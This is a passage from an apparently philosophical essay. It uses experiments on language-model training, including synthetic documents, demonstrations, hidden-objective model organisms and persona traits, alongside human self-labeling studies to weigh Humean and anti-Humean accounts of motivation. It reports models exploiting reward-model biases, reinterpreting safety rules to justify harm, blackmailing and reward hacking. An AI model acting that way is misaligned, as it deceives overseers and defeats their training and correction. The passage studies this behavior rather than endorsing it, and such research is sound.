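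Enough demonstrations made up for leaving out the documents, which suggests that demonstrations can supply the same beliefs. This is probably because the demonstrations included written reasoning. An assistant that explains why it accepts being replaced states many of the same claims as the documents, so demonstrations of this kind teach beliefs as well as conduct. This makes it harder to treat documents as the source of beliefs and demonstrations as the source of desires.

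The reproduction also replaced some of the demonstrations with ones that violated the spec. When 2% were replaced, Qwen2.5 made harmful choices 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it hadn't. When 20% were replaced, the model trained on the documents made harmful choices 67% of the time, close to Qwen2.5's starting rate. Documents protected this model more than they protected the ship dispatcher, which mostly stopped following its charter when 2% of its examples conflicted with it.

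### Rules and reasons

Rationalists think that beliefs can produce desires, so they would expect a model to behave better if it learns why a rule is worth following. On the intention reading, a trained-in description is also more likely to be an intention if the model has a reason for the behavior. Li and colleagues tested whether reasons help by comparing three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower subrules and was about as long as the second. Each spec had its own documents and demonstrations, in equal amounts.

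Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful choices compared with the bare rules. Reasons were more effective at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Qwen3 did it in 6%, 2% and 0% of cases, respectively.

The rationalist can point out that a model was less likely to twist a rule when it understood the rule's purpose. But subrules helped too, and they don't explain why the conduct is good. A Humean can also treat the reasons as information, because someone who already wants to avoid harm will follow a rule more intelligently if she knows which harm it is meant to prevent.

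Kutasov and colleagues found a similar difference between demonstrations with and without reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up opportunities for misconduct much like those in the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with hidden instructions to think carefully about ethics and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts still avoided misconduct but was more likely to discuss its values. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

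Conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked better still. Only 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct to roughly 1%, about as much as 85 million tokens of the assistant facing its own dilemmas did. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19%.

In these advice conversations, the assistant gives good advice but never has to resist a temptation to blackmail someone, so the model can't simply have copied that restraint. An anti-Humean could say that the model learned what makes blackmail wrong and that this belief kept it from blackmailing. But the assistant in the conversations also speaks as someone who cares about ethics, and training on its words could give the model that concern as well as the beliefs.

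### What demonstrations might add

The best case for the Humean account comes from an experiment on models with hidden aims. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated a study that Samuel Marks and others had published earlier that year. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. According to the documents, for instance, reward models give higher scores to replies with unnecessary decimal places.

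The researchers then trained the model on pairs of replies, favoring the reply in each pair that exploited more of these biases. They left out every pair that involved any of five particular biases. The model came to exploit those five more often too, although it had only read about them.

A Humean can explain this naturally by saying that the preference training gave the model a desire for high scores and the documents told it what gets them. Believing that reward models like decimal places gives you no reason to use them unless you care about scores. The opponent can reply that the model may just have learned to portray an assistant with 52 odd habits, most of which it had practiced. Researchers could test between these explanations by telling the model that a new reward model dislikes decimal places. If the model wants high scores, it should stop using them, but if it is portraying the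 character, it might continue.

The kind of training also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a copy only on high-scoring replies, with no low-scoring ones for comparison, it didn't extend its behavior to the five biases in the same way. Those replies should have been enough to connect the documents to the speaker, so preference training seems to have added something else. It may have added a goal, because comparing replies, unlike seeing single examples, shows what makes one better than another.

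Hahm and colleagues provide the best evidence for the opponent. They trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. The models showed neither trait until further training on examples of one also brought out the other. The researchers also tried using a prompt instead of the examples. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. When a model trained on documents about Acaciawl was prompted to express a love of owls, it named the acacia as its favorite tree in 56% of responses. Another character, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Models trained on documents about Quanquer stated the aim of conquering humanity in 47% of responses when prompted to show the interest in physics. Without the documents, the same prompts produced neither the preference for acacias nor the aim of conquest.

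Here the researchers didn't use demonstrations to train a desire into the model. The prompt asked for one trait, and the model added the other, as if it had worked out which character it was supposed to be. This suggests demonstrations can work by identifying the speaker. A Humean can still say the desires are the character's, as on the persona reading, or that the model wants to write what such a character would. But both explanations give up the claim that demonstrations supply the desire.

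Demonstrations may also teach a model only how to do a task. In the ship-dispatch experiment, the sample assignments didn't indicate whether to follow the charter or save money. The full results for GLM-4.5-Air include its choices before it saw any sample assignments. The table shows how often the model followed the charter, counting only cases in which it chose either the crew the charter required or the cheapest crew.

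| Documents about | Before sample assignments | After sample assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subjects | 70% | 40% |
| Dispatchers who follow the charter | 70% | 93% |
| Dispatchers who save money | 39% | 5% |

These shares are rough, because more than half of the answers in the top left cell were unusable and the models often chose some other crew. But the documents about saving money had a clear effect before the models saw any sample assignments, while the documents about the charter seem to have had none. The charter requires a dispatcher to apply up to seven tests in order, while finding the cheapest crew takes only multiplication and addition. The model may have been inclined to follow the charter but unable to work out what it required until it had seen sample assignments.

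About half of the documents in this experiment contained worked cases, so the researchers also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on documents without any. Before the sample assignments, the documents about saving money reduced the model's preference for the charter's choice from about 70% to 53%, so description alone had a modest effect. The charter documents helped only after the sample assignments, when the model followed the charter in 37% of all cases. A model trained without such documents followed it in 22%, and one whose documents included worked cases did so in 65%.

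Other results fit neither the Humean account nor the opponent's. During the test, the researchers told charter-trained models that they were AI dispatchers, which should have helped if the models hadn't connected the documents to themselves. The researchers also told the models to follow the charter, which should have helped if the models lacked a motive. Neither made a significant difference, but giving the models the full text of the charter did. The models could answer questions about the charter, so they had probably learned its rules but failed to use them when writing a one-line answer.

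The same researchers also trained models on documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, which ends lines with two semicolons and has a third truth value called "Perhaps". They then trained the models on sample programs that used four of the language's unusual rules but not another four. After this training, the models followed the other four rules less often than before. They seem to have learned what the sample programs looked like, because a model with the goal of writing correct Python 4, or one that had learned it was a Python 4 programmer, should have followed all eight rules.

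Google DeepMind had a similar problem with Gemini. Its researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on reasonable examples. The model began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A desire to understand the user wouldn't lead to that, so demonstrations can produce a habit where a Humean would expect a desire.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

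To find out whether demonstrations supply a desire or only a connection, researchers would have to provide each without the other. They could start with documents about an invented assistant, Wren, that follows its maker's style guide. The rules should be easy, such as giving temperatures in Celsius and writing dates in words, so that a failure can't be due to lack of skill.

The researchers would then make four copies of the model. The first would get no further training on the subject. The second would train on conversations in which the assistant says that it is Wren and who made it, but never mentions a date or a temperature. This would connect the documents to the speaker without demonstrating the behavior they describe. The third would train on conversations in which an unnamed assistant follows whatever style guide is in its prompt, even when a user finds this inconvenient. This would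 give the copy a motive to follow style guides without telling it that it is Wren. The fourth would get both kinds of training. Comparing these with four more copies that had never read about Wren would show how much of any change came from the documents.

In the test, a user would ask for a weather report without mentioning Wren or the guide. If demonstrations only connect a belief to the speaker, the copy trained only to know that it is Wren should follow the guide about as often as the copy with both identity and motive training. If demonstrations have to supply a desire, knowing that it is Wren should have little effect on how often the model follows the guide unless it also has the motive. The interaction formula, applied to identity and motive training instead of documents and examples, would distinguish these results. The opponent predicts a value near zero, and the Humean predicts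 a clearly positive one.

The researchers would also have to check that the second copy takes itself to be Wren, for example by asking it which of several companies made the assistant that is answering. Otherwise, it might fail to follow the guide only because it didn't believe it was Wren. If this copy did follow the guide, Humeans could no longer say that the demonstrations supplied the desire, but they could still say that the model had wanted, ever since pretraining, to write what Wren would write.

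## What human self-concept research shows

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people act out descriptions of themselves by telling them what they are like, or asking them what they will do, and then watching how they behave. Nobody trains people to predict text, so if they do act out these descriptions, a desire to predict text can't be the only thing that turns a description into behavior.

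### Children who heard that they were tidy

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders not to litter. They repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy and another that they should be, and left a third group alone. According to a student's summary by Cass (2014), each group was a single class and the treatment lasted eight days. To measure littering, the experimenters gave the children a written assignment and told them to put it in the bin afterward. Before the treatment, 15% of the first class did so, compared with 16% of the second and 20% of the control class. The class told it was tidy improved the most and kept its gains at a test two weeks later, when the effect of telling children that they should be tidy had disappeared.

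In a second study, the researchers told second graders either that they were good at math or that they were motivated to do well in it. Both descriptions worked better than telling children what they should be like or telling them nothing.

These studies are the closest human counterparts to training a model on a description, but they are weak evidence. The littering study had only one class per treatment, so a difference between the classes or their teachers could explain its result. Calling a child tidy is also praise, and she may pick up litter to earn more of it. In the math study, children who simply received rewards for solving problems also did well. A Humean can also easily explain why "you are good at math" worked, since a child who already wants to do well has more reason to try if she thinks she can succeed.

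Miller and colleagues suggest that telling people what they should be often fails because it implies that they aren't like that yet. If so, telling the children that they should be tidy also implicitly described them as untidy.

Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tested unflattering descriptions as well as flattering ones. Some people who had just given to a charity heard that they were charitable, and some who had refused heard that they were uncharitable. When a second charity asked for money, the people labeled charitable gave more than other donors, and the people labeled uncharitable gave less than others who had refused. Bratman doubted that people fulfill unwelcome expectations of themselves as readily as welcome ones, but this result suggests that they fulfill some unwelcome ones. However, the people labeled uncharitable may also have given less because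 the label annoyed them and they blamed charities for it.

### Predicting one's own behavior

People can also supply the description themselves. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported that people often mispredict what they will do, but that making a prediction moves their later behavior toward what they predicted. Someone who wrongly predicts that she would agree to collect for a charity becomes more likely to agree when the charity calls. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". In *Asking attitude, intention and prediction questions as a social influence technique*, Van Steen, Joinson and Carruthers credit Sherman with discovering what psychologists now call the question-behavior effect, in which asking people about a behavior changes how likely they are to do it.

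The effect seems to be real but small. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. Some individual results are larger. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *Can answering questions change health behaviours* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) found a smaller average effect of 0.14 standard deviations across 96 studies, and the effect varied with a study's risk of bias.

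However, asking a woman whether she will floss doesn't tell her that she flosses. The question may affect her behavior through her answer, which is a belief about what she will do, or it may only remind her of flossing. Most of these studies compare people who answered a question with people who didn't, so they can't separate these two explanations.

### "Voter" and "voting"

Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011), in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, tried a much subtler description. Shortly before an election, they gave people one of two versions of a ten-question survey. For example, one version asked how important it was to them "to be a voter", and the other asked how important it was "to vote". Earlier research had found that a noun suggests a more lasting trait, so "I am a basketball fan" sounds stronger than "I watch basketball a lot".

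In the 2008 presidential election in California, 95.5% of the people who had read "voter" turned out, compared with 81.8% of those who had read "vote". In New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. These are very large effects for a change of wording. Even letters that threaten to publicize the names of people who don't vote raise turnout by only 2.3 percentage points on average. But the California experiment had 88 participants, so the difference there was about six people.

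*Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison by telephone with 4,468 registered voters before primary elections in three states. Turnout was 30.1% with the noun and 31.1% with the verb. A short ordinary message about the election raised turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with a call about grocery shopping, so a call could influence these voters. People who heard the noun gave the interviewer more positive ratings of participation on seven of the ten questions, but they didn't vote more often. Documents about AI similarly change language models' stated values more easily than their conduct.

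The original researchers objected that few people care about being a voter in a primary, especially since nearly half of these primaries were uncontested. Gerber and Huber had already run a second replication in November 2015, during three elections for governor and one for mayor. They published it in 2018 and again reported no effect.

In their 2019 reply, *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien reanalyzed the data from this second replication and argued that it had found the effect after all. The replicators had adjusted their estimates for 95 other variables, many of them closely related, which can make an estimate depend heavily on a few people. Bryan and colleagues instead ran 270 analyses that they considered reasonable. In the median estimate, the noun raised turnout by 3.6 percentage points, and about half of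 the analyses gave a statistically significant result. In a larger set of analyses that included the replicators' own choices, the median was 4.2 points among people who took the survey one or two days before the election. Bryan and colleagues found little or no effect among people who took it three days before.

This is a serious criticism, because the replicators' estimates were much lower than those from nearly any other analysis. But Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't impartial, and they used a one-tailed test of significance, which is easier to pass than a two-tailed one. Their estimate is also less than half the size of the original effects.

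In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) report a new experiment, which is better evidence than another analysis of old data. They registered their analysis in advance and surveyed people online the day before an important election, the 2016 presidential race. The table shows all five experiments on turnout.

| Election | People compared | Turnout with "vote" | Difference with "voter" |
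|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2008 (California) | 88 | 82% | +14 points |
| Governor, 2009 (New Jersey) | 214 | 79% | +11 points |
| Primaries, 2014 (three states) | 4,468 | 31% | −1 point |
| Governors and a mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | 44% | −2 points, or about +4 in the reanalysis |
| President, 2016 (seven states) | 1,678 | 79% | −3 points |

In the last experiment the standard error was 2 points, so even a true effect of 4 points would be hard to reconcile with the result. The estimate for the three most competitive states was +0.8 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is consistent with a 4-point effect there. I think the noun probably does little or nothing for turnout in general, but it may work better for other behaviors. FORRT's *When cheating would make you 'a cheater'*, an entry in a catalog of replications, records one successful replication of the finding that people cheat less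 when a message warns them against being "a cheater". The combined effect across the replication's five experiments was small.

In human studies, asking people about a behavior changes it slightly on average. Telling people what they are like may change it more, but the studies that suggest this are old, and at least one was very small. None of these effects is close in size to the largest ones in language models, such as the fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 1% when Tice and colleagues' base model was trained on positive documents last.

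### What the rival explanations add

Even if the children became tidier because they came to believe that they were tidy, this would count against Hume's theory only if nothing else were needed to explain why the belief motivated them. Most psychological theories include something besides the belief in their explanation.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains where the belief comes from. When people are unsure what they think or feel, they infer it from their own behavior, much as an observer would. In an example adapted from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a student who isn't sure how much he cares about schoolwork may judge by how much of it he does. A child who has just picked up a wrapper could have done so because she is tidy or because the teacher was looking, and a label can help her decide which. But the theory does much less to explain why a child who has concluded that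 she is tidy would pick up the next wrapper. It fits some of the model experiments better than the labeling ones. For example, GPT-4o inferred from German replies that it was Pangolin, going from behavior to self-description.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance includes a motive. People feel an unpleasant tension when their beliefs, including beliefs about their own behavior, don't fit together, and they act to reduce it. A child who believes she is tidy would feel this tension if she dropped a wrapper on the floor, and she can avoid it by using the bin. A Humean would count her aversion to the tension as a desire.

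William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think poorly of themselves, because this makes their dealings with others more predictable. This desire is close to Velleman's desire for self-understanding, except that it concerns other people's opinions as well as one's own. It could explain why someone who firmly believed he was uncharitable would keep refusing to give. It explains Kraut's result less well, because a stranger's remark is unlikely to give anyone a firm view of himself.

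The simplest motive is wanting others to think well of us. In *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980) used this motive to reinterpret experiments that psychologists had explained by dissonance. They argued that people excuse or justify conduct that threatens their identity in front of a real or imagined audience. Being called tidy by a teacher gives a child a reputation to keep, and a man who has already been called uncharitable has less to lose by refusing another request for a donation.

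Bryan and colleagues also appeal to a desire, saying that people seek to "assume or affirm valued personal identities". One of the researchers told National Geographic that the noun has to name an identity people want. He thought "energy saver" wasn't desirable enough. If "voter" motivates only people who want to be voters, the experiment is a clear example of Humean motivation.

An anti-Humean can reply that these desires are as speculative as the one Sinhababu attributes to Roberta. Wood and colleagues found little support for dissonance as an explanation of the question-behavior effect. But they had to test it indirectly, by rating how uncomfortable people would probably feel if they acted inconsistently, so dissonance could still be the right explanation.

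Sherman's own explanation comes closest to what the anti-Humean needs. A person predicts what she will do by imagining doing it, and this may make the act come to mind more easily later or seem more likely. Other psychologists have suggested that people mistake the ease of imagining an act for a sign that they will do it, and that this expectation then produces the act. This account doesn't involve a wish for consistency or approval. If it were correct, a belief about one's own future behavior would help cause that behavior, as in the self-predictor argument.

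But Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation either, and other results suggest that existing desires matter. The effect is larger for behavior that people consider desirable, and some studies found that asking people about something they disliked made them less likely to do it. Expectation alone would explain that result only if people who disliked the act predicted that they wouldn't do it. The human research shows that a belief about oneself can be one of the causes of an action, but Humeans accept this, so the research doesn't clearly favor either side.

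### How far the comparison with language models goes

Descriptions reach people and models differently. A teacher who calls a child tidy has usually seen how she behaves, and the child can compare the remark with what she knows about herself and reject it. A developer can write thousands of documents about behavior that a model has never shown, and each training step makes the statements more probable regardless of what the model did before. Miller and colleagues thought that describing children worked partly because it hid the attempt to persuade them. This seems to matter less for models, since most of the implanted claims were no weaker when Slocum and colleagues warned that the documents were fabricated.

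A child who hears "you are tidy" knows that the description is about her. The human experiments don't test what happens without that knowledge, so the labeling studies are relevant to a language model only if it takes the description to be about itself. The GPT-3 models could answer as Pangolin without believing that they were Pangolin, and Claude models give different answers about "Claude" and "you". These cases may be more like an actor who reads that her character is tidy and picks up a wrapper on stage, which we wouldn't explain by her self-concept.

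People also face consequences for acting out of character. The child may disappoint her teacher, and the voter may feel that she has let herself down. After training, a model that has learned "I answer in German" isn't penalized for answering in English, and we have no good evidence that doing so produces anything like discomfort. Reinforcement learning can penalize a reply during training, but it penalizes whatever the developer chose to discourage, which need not be inconsistency with a self-description.

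People and models may be more alike in how they respond when a description is harder to follow. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behavior that is easy to perform, and the model trained on both charter documents and a few contrary examples followed its charter less often as doing so became more expensive. The similarity is loose, because the model was spending an imaginary shipping company's money, while people who vote give up their own time.

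A language model can seem to want consistency, because characters in text mostly stay the same and a model that predicts text well will tend to keep them that way. According to dissonance theory, a woman who thinks of herself as a regular voter and remembers missing the last election should feel more pressure to vote in the next one. A model that only predicts text should instead become less likely to return to a character it has just broken. In the persona calculation, for example, one English reply from Pangolin made another more likely.

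Researchers could adapt Sherman's experiment to test whether a model has a desire for consistency or only continues the pattern in the conversation. They would ask an assistant to predict whether it would agree to an unusual request, make the request later in the same conversation, and compare its answer with that of a copy that had made no prediction. If the assistant's answers moved toward its predictions, they would then show other copies a conversation in which the assistant had predicted that it would agree and then refused a similar request. A desire for consistency should make these copies more likely to agree the next time, to make up for the refusal, while continuing the pattern should make them more likely to refuse again.

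People and base models also seem to respond differently to unflattering descriptions. The researcher who spoke to National Geographic said the team had started using nouns such as "energy hog" to discourage waste, but without success so far, and the question-behavior effect is weaker for behavior that people consider less desirable. Base models seem less selective. Tice and colleagues' base model chose misaligned actions much more often after reading negative documents last, and Hu and colleagues' negative documents raised reward hacking by more than their positive ones lowered it. If a wish to claim good identities drove these models' behavior, we would expect negative descriptions to have less effect than positive ones. The human explanations are therefore hard to apply to base models, even though descriptions are followed by matching behavior in both.
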